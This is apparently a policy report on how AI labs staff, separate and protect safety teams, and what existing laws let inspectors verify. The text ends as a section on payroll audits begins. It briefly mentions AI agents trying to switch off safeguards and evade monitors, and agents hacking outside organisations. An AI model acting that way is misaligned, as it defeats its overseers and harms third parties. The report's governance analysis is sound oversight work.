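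If safety researchers report to their own manager, whose job is safety, a product lead close to a launch can no longer reassign them to fix bugs. This slows coordination, because a safety researcher who wants to change how the lab trains its models now has to persuade another department. The protection also stops at any manager the two teams share. If the heads of safety and capabilities both report to a chief research officer, that officer can settle every dispute in favour of the launch.

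A protected budget fixes the safety teams' salaries and computing power for a period, such as a year, and executives need approval from outside the research organisation to cut it. This guards against a lab keeping a safety team but denying it resources, which people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said happened there. The drawback is that some computing power is wasted. If a lab reserves 20,000 chips for safety and the researchers use 80 percent of them on an average day, 4,000 sit idle. The lab could lend those to another team, but a team in the middle of a training run won't want to give them back.

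If the head of safety reports to the board, the directors appoint that person, set their pay and must approve any dismissal. This protects the head of safety from the chief executive as well as the product managers. It takes up directors' time, though, and only works if some of them understand the subject and have no strong reason to side with management. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also sit on the company's board.

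The strongest option is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit that the lab funds but doesn't control. The lab's executives then can't fire the researchers or dissolve their team. But the nonprofit needs an agreement for every model it wants to study, and the lab will hesitate to share its most valuable secrets with people it doesn't employ. One compromise is to have outsiders work inside the lab. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations began working this way in November 2026. A wholly owned subsidiary would get access more easily, but the lab would choose its directors, so it would protect the researchers little better than a department would.

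Full independence also conflicts with the counting rule suggested earlier, which counts the researchers whose work the lab's management directs. If the hypothetical lab moved 100 of its 600 safety researchers to an independent nonprofit, they would no longer be counted, and the lab's safety share would fall from 50 to 45 percent. To allow this arrangement, the rule would need an exception.

Most of these measures do not change how researchers are paid. Researchers with their own manager, budget and access to the board still lose money if a delayed launch lowers the value of their shares. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI offered some researchers equity increases of $20 million or more to stop them leaving. For someone with $20 million in shares, a delay that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost $1 million. Staff who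 judge whether a model is safe to release can also be paid partly in equity. OpenAI advertised a salary of $550,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, whose work feeds into release decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

A rule could require labs to pay safety staff in cash or in shares of a broad market fund. That would remove the conflict, but many good researchers would refuse the job if their capabilities colleagues could become far richer. The restriction makes more sense for the few people who approve releases than for all 600.

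### Research, assurance and audit

The right degree of separation depends on the job, and people often use "the safety team" for three different jobs. Suppose a lab builds a monitor that flags AI agents trying to switch off safeguards. Safety researchers invent and improve the monitor. The internal assurance team tries to get an agent past it undetected and checks that the monitor is running everywhere the lab says it is. Internal auditors then check whether the assurance team ran those tests, whether managers acted on the failures, and whether the board heard about them.

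In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI adapts a framework that banking and other industries use to divide responsibility for managing risk. The people who develop and sell products form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business.

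*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" to mean a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are. Outside directors need this help because they work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them. The auditors can also take reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

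Safety researchers don't fit neatly into the three lines. Schuett puts AI research in the first line, including safety measures such as retraining a model on carefully chosen data. Technical safety teams could take on second-line duties, but they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and Schuett thinks companies should generally not give them that role. A lab could therefore hire hundreds of safety researchers to satisfy a quota and still have nobody whose job is to check the controls. In the 2023 paper, Schuett found no public sign that the frontier labs had an internal audit function or a chief risk officer.

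| | Safety research | Internal assurance team | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find ways to make models safer | Check that safety controls work | Check that the board gets a true account of them |
| Access needed | Frontier models, chips, the people who train them | Live systems, with surprise tests | Records, interviews, the directors |
| Suitable separation | Own manager and protected budget | Head appointed by the board, no pay tied to launches | Reports only to the board |
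| Counts towards the safety share | Yes | Only staff who run experiments on models | No |

The last two rows are suggestions for a rule, not part of Schuett's framework. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar division for a possible US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The project would have internal auditors and a separate risk monitoring team, independent of the people who manage the risks, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.

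Auditing the separation should be fairly cheap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of a company's governance. Model audits need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. Governance audits, which look at who makes decisions and who can override them, cost the least and stay valid longest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit might still arrive three releases late. They see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists.

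The evidence that the three lines reduce risk is thin. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,500 internal auditors, 75 percent said that their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. There is a little more evidence on internal audit alone. In one survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though they may have been wrong. Schuett also quotes critics who argue that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is" and therefore warn of false security.

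### The case for working side by side

Separation can damage safety research, because researchers often can't study a problem without the people who caused it. In 2026 the safety researcher Tomek Korbak was investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, mentions this work. The cause could have been in almost any part of the models' training, so a researcher who could see only the finished models would have struggled to find it.

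Labs also have to use a safety method for it to help. The engineers who train the next model decide what goes into it, and they are more likely to accept a method from someone who sits with them, knows their deadlines and has tested it on their code. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reached OpenAI's products in roughly this way. OpenAI gave a similar reason for reorganising its research, safety and policy teams in 2024, saying it wanted them to work together more closely. A separate safety department may also lead other staff to think that safety isn't their job.

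But people who work side by side with a launch team also feel its deadline pressure. Schuett observes that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations too, and may play down worrying results, perhaps without noticing, because they want to release it. The pressure seems to be growing. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, according to a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

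The two arguments mostly concern different jobs. Korbak's work needed contact with the training teams, whereas someone deciding whether a model passed its safety test doesn't need a close relationship with them. A rule could guarantee safety researchers access to the lab's best models and training meetings, while keeping their pay, budget and performance reviews outside the capabilities organisation. Giving the same freedom to the assurance team, whose findings can delay a launch, would be riskier.

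### How three labs arrange it now

Chen's memo announced that OpenAI was merging the leadership of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Glaese reports to Chen, so safety researchers at OpenAI have their own manager, but anyone who wants to delay a model has to convince executives who are also responsible for producing it.

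OpenAI has a second channel through its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which lists the Safety and Security Committee as part of its own board. The committee can halt a release. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure. That gives the committee a legal footing that no safety team has. But it is made up of directors rather than research staff, and it depends on what people inside the company tell it.

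Anthropic also combines the roles at the top. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, already its chief science officer. Under that month's version of the policy, Kaplan and the chief executive made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate, then informed the board. But Anthropic has two features that OpenAI lacks. A trust whose members hold no shares in the company can elect some of its directors, and an Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in the company's own alignment work. That team is close to an internal assurance team, though it also does research.

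Google DeepMind's 2024 summary of its safety research described two teams within a single safety and alignment organisation. One studied the long-term alignment of advanced AI and tested models for dangerous capabilities, while the other did safety training for the current Gemini models. Before a release, a group outside the model development team runs what the company calls assurance evaluations, using questions that the developers haven't seen. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal councils for approval. This is a clearer division between building and checking than the other two labs describe, but the councils are made up of Google's own staff.

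None of these documents describes a safety budget that executives can't cut, or a head of safety whom only the board can dismiss. On the scale above, the labs have reached the second degree for researchers and parts of the fourth for release decisions.

### OpenAI's closed teams

OpenAI has closed at least three dedicated safety teams since 2024. Superalignment, the team with the 20 percent compute pledge, lasted about ten months of its planned four years. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research, and Carrier Management (2024) reported that some moved to other groups. OpenAI said the change would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left for Anthropic after complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

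AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were prepared for very powerful AI, closed in October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned at the same time and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready. Brundage left mainly to publish more freely and be independent of the industry, and didn't present the resignation as a protest. Other teams took on the remaining staff.

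A month earlier, OpenAI had set up Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam to keep the company's work in line with its aim of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, after about 17 months, and said that the staff would go on doing similar work. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) describes a bigger change, in which Achiam moved to a largely symbolic post as chief futurist, with no power to review products before launch, and safety staff moved into the business lines. Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, giving no specific grievance in a farewell message and suggesting that people could now pursue the same mission outside the leading labs.

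These cases don't show that OpenAI did less safety work after each closure. Most of the staff seem to have moved rather than left, and nobody outside has comparable headcounts from before and after. Only Superalignment was mainly a technical research team, so the other two cases are weak evidence about the researchers who would count toward a quota. Fast-growing companies also reorganise often, and it is unclear whether OpenAI closes safety teams more often than other teams.

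The closures do show that a separate team is of little use if the executives it might inconvenience can dissolve it. Superalignment had well-known leaders, a public mission and a promise of computing power, but it closed less than a quarter of the way through its planned life. Unless a staffing rule applied all year, a lab could dissolve its safety team the day after an inspection.

A rule also has to say what counts as closing a team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that the two sides agreed on most facts: senior people in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all reported to Jain, so in its view the team still existed. An inspector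 would need a definition to settle such a dispute, for example that a team has a named head, a list of members, a written purpose and its own budget.

The lab should still be able to reorganise, since a permanent ban on closing safety teams would preserve bad ones. A reasonable compromise would let the lab close a safety team only after the board's safety committee has voted for it and recorded its reasons, and would keep the team's budget and positions in safety for a year afterwards.

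Even if a safety team is protected from closure, the lab can still dismiss its members. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The three deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. They also write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a lab has to be able to fire people who leak secrets. But if the board's committee had to review the dismissal of senior safety staff, the decision would at least not rest with the managers those staff had criticised.

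### Independent risk managers in banks

AI labs have no long record of truly independent safety teams, so the best evidence on whether independence works comes from elsewhere. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used data from 1995 to 2010 on 72 large American bank holding companies. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were. It covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

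Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on the worst trading days of the year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. A related study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

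Neither study could assign risk managers to banks at random. A cautious bank may choose both a powerful risk officer and safer loans, in which case forcing a reckless bank to appoint one would achieve less than the studies suggest. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out statistically, but such methods can't remove the doubt completely. Their index also gives more weight to seniority and pay than to separation. A risk officer in a separate building with a junior salary would score badly, which suggests that a rule should address the rank of the head of safety as much as the organisation chart.

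The comparison is also weaker because a bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its loans fail, so its directors want to hear about the danger. Much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people with no connection to the lab, and directors who represent investors may care less about that harm. A reporting line to the board is more useful if some directors have a duty to the public.

### Stock analysts after 2003

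Wall Street is a closer match to the proposed rule, because regulators there forced companies to separate two groups of staff. Investment banks employed analysts to advise the public on which shares to buy. The same banks earned large fees from the companies that issued those shares, and investigators found analysts publicly praising stocks that they ridiculed in private emails. In the Global Settlement of April 2003, ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate the analysts from the bankers. Bankers could no longer set the research budget or influence analysts' pay, the two groups had separate reporting lines, and analysts could no longer help win new banking clients.

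Stock recommendations became less favorable around this time. Brad Barber and colleagues found in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (2006) that the share of "buy" ratings fell from 74 percent in mid-2000 to 42 percent in June 2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2 to 17 percent. But the stock market had crashed in between, and a 2002 rule had already made firms publish how many of each rating they gave, so we can't attribute the whole change to separation.

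Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) used a better test. They compared analysts whose bank did business with the company they rated to analysts whose bank did not. Before the reforms, the first group was more likely to give an optimistic rating. Afterwards that difference disappeared, although the first group was still reluctant to give a pessimistic one. Recommendations as a whole also became less informative, judging by how share prices reacted to them. Safety researchers cut off from the training teams could similarly become less biased but also less well informed.

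The most useful result for a rule-writer comes from Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller (2017), who compared the banks that had signed the settlement with other large banks, which had to follow only the industry's own new rules on conflicts of interest. Bias fell substantially at the settlement banks but persisted at the others. Both groups had rules on paper, but the settlement banks had also paid heavy penalties, were under a court order and knew that regulators were watching them, which probably explains the difference.

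Even the settlement became less effective where the rewards were large enough. In 2014 the industry's regulator fined ten banks a total of $43.5 million for using analysts to compete for a role in the planned stock market listing of Toys "R" Us. Several of them had signed the settlement a decade earlier. An inspector of AI labs would similarly have to keep checking who attends which meetings and who decides whose bonus long after a lab has formally separated its teams.

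### NASA after the Columbia accident

Of the three examples, NASA's is the closest to safety work at a lab because it concerns engineers and physical danger. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule, and it also funded the safety staff who were supposed to challenge it.

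The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. On the five-degree scale, this combines a distinct manager with a protected budget. It also adds the power to refuse a programme manager who wants to fly with a known defect, which none of the five degrees includes.

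The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011 and lost no more crews. That record is weaker evidence than it looks. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss is

(111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68.

So there was about a two-in-three chance of the same record even if the reforms had achieved nothing. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, and nobody can separate the effect of those changes from that of the new authority. Independence didn't quickly solve the foam problem either. On the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, a large piece came off again, though it missed the shuttle.

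The next launch tested whether independent engineers could stop a flight. At the review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because they wanted to redesign another part of the foam first. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight went well.

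Unlike the engineers in 2003, the two officials most responsible for safety got their objection to the top of the agency. Griffin overruled them and the shuttle flew, which some would call a failure of independence, but he had to take personal responsibility for that decision in front of everyone at the review. A staffing rule could demand at least as much from a lab. It could name the one person who may overrule the head of safety, and require that person to sign a written reason that the board and the inspector can read.

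## What inspectors may demand under present laws and pledges

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York requires AI labs to assign a minimum share of staff to safety, and no bill now under debate appears to propose one. SB 27, the California bill described earlier, mostly limits how labs use computing power. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The board might be able to enforce a staffing minimum, but Congress would first have to set one.

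For now, inspectors have to look for staffing evidence under rules that serve other purposes. To check what share of a lab's research staff works on safety, they need the number of research staff, a list of the people the lab counts as safety staff, and records of what those people did.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short agreement on AI safety at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised to set up.

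The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups.

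The accord sets no size for the internal team. The team checks controls, so it is an internal assurance team rather than a group of safety researchers. The hypothetical lab with 1,200 research staff could satisfy the second layer by appointing ten people, or 0.8 percent of that number, without employing anyone to study how to make its next model safer.

The companies' promises are voluntary. The accord they signed creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text does mention that laws or regulations might follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

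The September text gave no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met administration officials on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

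The White House also described the second layer, the internal team, differently in December. In September, the team was to check that the monitoring worked. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, which says that the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A lab could read this as letting the people who run its monitors serve as the internal team, which would leave no one inside the company to check them. An auditor should hold the lab to the September wording.

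The external auditor could learn something about staffing while checking the controls. Suppose a lab's monitors raise 400 alerts a day, but its staff have time to investigate only 100. The control is failing for lack of people, and the auditor should report that. But the finding would show only that one team was too small, and the auditor would have no reason to count the lab's alignment researchers or ask how many people work on capabilities.

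Outsiders may never see the auditor's findings, because none of the four layers includes a duty to publish them or send them to the government. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has a working group on the accord and is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A lab that hired no auditor would break a promise to the president, which may hurt it politically, but it would owe no fine under the accord.

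### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of serious harm on a large scale. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

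The code comes closer to a staffing rule than the accord does. Signatories promise that their boards will oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to everyone responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but gives no number or ratio. It is much more exact about incidents, setting deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

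An official who thought a lab had too few safety staff would therefore have to show what the shortage had prevented. They might show, for example, that the lab released a model before its 12 evaluators had finished a promised test, and that its board had refused to hire more. Showing that 5 percent of staff worked on safety would prove little by itself. The code also covers only people who manage systemic risks from the company's models. A researcher studying how to supervise much stronger future models might not be assigned that responsibility, so a lab could cut that research without obviously breaking the commitment.

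The code is more specific about separation. Its division of responsibility resembles the three lines of defence. Executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also be responsible for research or products, supports and monitors that work. Another party, such as a head of internal audit, reports to the board or another independent body on whether the arrangements are adequate. A large company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if it does all of this and gives oversight to a board committee or similar body.

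An official would have an obvious reason to ask about OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, which put research and safety under the same executives. If one of those executives were also OpenAI's designated monitor of systemic risk, the company would have trouble claiming the presumption. But OpenAI may have given that job to someone else, and it could also argue that a different arrangement works just as well.

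The code also requires signatories to keep, and be able to produce on request, records of the processes, measures and key decisions in their management of systemic risk, along with detailed descriptions of their models, evaluations and safeguards. A board decision to approve or refuse more evaluators should count as a key decision. The required records do not include staff lists or time records, and companies may wait until the EU's AI Office asks before compiling scattered information.

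### How the EU can enforce it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. It could ask OpenAI how many people work on systemic risk and how the board chose that number, if it tied the question to a duty in the Act. It would have more trouble justifying a request for the number of capabilities researchers, which is also needed to calculate the share of staff who work on safety.

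A company that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesman added in September that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

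The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the rules, which entered into force on 10 August and cover how companies must give technical access. An evaluation would reveal little about staffing. Testers may find that a model helps with cyberattacks, but they can't tell from its answers how many people tried to prevent it.

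On-site inspections would be more useful for staffing evidence, and they are the closest thing in present law to a staffing audit. Article 75a of the EU AI Act, added in summer 2026, lets officials enter a company's premises, copy its records and ask staff for explanations. Officials could compare a safety team's staff list with its project files, then ask some of the people listed what they work on.

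However, the inspection power covers only some AI systems, not the models themselves. It applies where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). ChatGPT seems to fall into the first group, since OpenAI built it on its own models. Officials would still need a purpose connected with the Act's rules for that system, and they can enter only premises in the EU, which excludes the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and of Google DeepMind in London.

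The AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mills counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

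The EU AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Its new questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Virkkunen did not list staffing among the topics, though an official could reasonably ask who does the monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so the first dispute may be about the AI Office's authority rather than safety teams.

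### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. A lab could meet this requirement by naming a responsible officer and describing a review committee, without saying how many people work on safety. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

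SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab that announced that half its researchers work on safety, knowing the true share was a fifth, might well break the law. But SB 53 does not require labs to publish that share, so the legally safest course is to give no number.

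*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but argues that California needs a stronger system of evaluators and assessors, and enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

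This gap in verification would also affect a staffing rule. If a lab states in its framework that "a dedicated team reviews every model", a state official needs someone qualified to find out whether the team exists and has time to do the reviews. SB 53 sets up no routine inspections to check this.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year.

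That department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to use enough qualified staff to manage their cyber risks, and to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board. Those rules set no ratio either, but the department's examiners have experience judging whether a specialist team is adequate, which would be useful if New York ever wrote a similar rule for AI labs.

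### A stock market listing

Labs may have to disclose more about headcount under securities law than under these AI laws. American rules require companies that sell shares to the public to state how many people they employ and to describe other facts about their workforce that are material to the business. By September 2026, Anthropic had drafted a prospectus for a listing, Basu reports. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

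A lab's total headcount would cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, so it wouldn't give an inspector the right denominator for calculating the safety team's share. It would be less informative still for labs inside larger companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, whose reported staff totals don't show how many people build frontier models. A lab might choose to describe the size of its safety team because investors worry about lawsuits or accidents, and it would then have a strong reason to get the number right.

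### Employees who report a false count

Some of the best evidence about staffing would come from employees, who know whether a colleague listed as safety staff does safety work. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A personnel analyst who noticed that a lab had suddenly reclassified 100 capabilities researchers as safety staff would probably not qualify.

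California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of a law or regulation. Unless a law sets a minimum share of staff for safety work, an employee who reports that a lab has too few safety researchers may be reporting only a bad decision, which the whistleblower law doesn't cover. Under a binding staffing rule, a shortfall or a false headcount sent to a regulator would be a violation, and the existing law would protect any employee who reported either.

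The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and the AI Office now runs an online tool for receiving reports. A researcher in San Francisco might still struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer. The Code of Practice's signs of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities, and anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns. The code does not require these surveys, but a lab that ran them would have useful evidence of whether its safety staff felt free to disagree.

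Legal protection also does little for someone who can't prove why they lost their job, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni suggests. A lab could likewise dismiss staff for taking the company documents they would need to prove that its reported headcount was false.

### What the companies propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, does not include safety staffing among its minimum requirements. The company does ask Congress for flexible hiring rules and more staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. Under the blueprint, the center would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release.

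For a staffing inspector, the most useful part of OpenAI's proposal is a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The audit would include internal controls and governance structures, so the auditor could ask to see the lab's reporting lines and vacancies, and what authority its head of safety has. A lab could make its staffing auditable by putting a staffing figure in its framework, but it wouldn't have to. OpenAI also wants protection for employees who report severe risks or safety failures to regulators or company leaders, which would help people whose complaint doesn't involve a clear breach of the law.

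Another part of the blueprint could prevent a state from adopting a staffing rule. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. If Congress agreed and set no staffing minimum, a lab could argue that California could no longer set one. OpenAI argues that a single national framework gives companies certainty, and a lab could hardly keep a different share of safety staff for each state. But if federal law overrode state rules, the staffing proposal would depend entirely on Congress.

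Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for federal transparency rules did not set a staffing minimum either. It would have made it illegal for a lab to lie about following its own safety framework, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would apply.

### Penalties compared with the cost of compliance

The hypothetical lab would need to hire 700 more safety researchers to reach half. At the average pay assumed earlier, $600,000 each, they would cost $420 million a year. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would cover a year's pay for fewer than two of them, and New York's higher penalty would cover five. Under the Schatz–Warner bill, one violation that lasted a full year could cost about $91 million, less than a quarter of that $420 million. An EU fine of 3 percent of sales would be $600 million if the lab had $20 billion in sales.

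None of these penalties currently applies to a low safety share, and a regulator could find several violations at once. But if a legislature added a staffing minimum to SB 53 without raising the penalty, paying one fine would be much cheaper than complying. Of these penalties, only the EU's maximum would exceed the cost of a year of hiring for this lab, and a regulator would rarely impose it for a first offence.

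| Instrument | Staffing evidence an outsider can obtain | Penalty | What a staffing audit would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The lab's own auditor can ask who runs and checks its controls; the public has no right to the findings | None | A required team size, a count of research staff, public results |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, information requests | The AI Office can ask how the lab allocates responsibility and resources for systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model | A numerical standard, a clear right to capabilities headcounts |
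| EU AI Act, inspections of certain AI systems | Officials can copy records and question staff at premises in the EU | Fines and periodic penalty payments | Entry to offices outside the EU, a staffing duty to check |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can read the lab's published description of its internal governance | Up to $1 million per violation | Headcounts, routine inspections |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Anyone can read the published safety protocols; a state office assesses large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | A duty to report headcounts, a definition of safety staff |
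| Securities law | Investors can see total employees at listed companies | Lawsuits and regulatory action over false statements | Research staff and safety staff as separate figures |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, not in force | A yearly outside auditor could examine controls and governance | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount given | A minimum share, a duty to publish staff numbers |

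## Auditing headcount and role definitions

The hypothetical lab now reports that 600 of its 1,200 research staff work on safety. To confirm this, an auditor has to check who the research staff are and what each of them does. The auditor can do most of the counting from the payroll. Finding out what people do takes longer, because almost every record of a researcher's work comes from the researcher or the lab.

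No lab is known to have gone through such an audit. The method must be borrowed from fields where auditors already count staff or allocate staff time among activities. Auditors would also need a rule giving them access to the labs, which current laws mostly don't provide.

### Starting from the payroll
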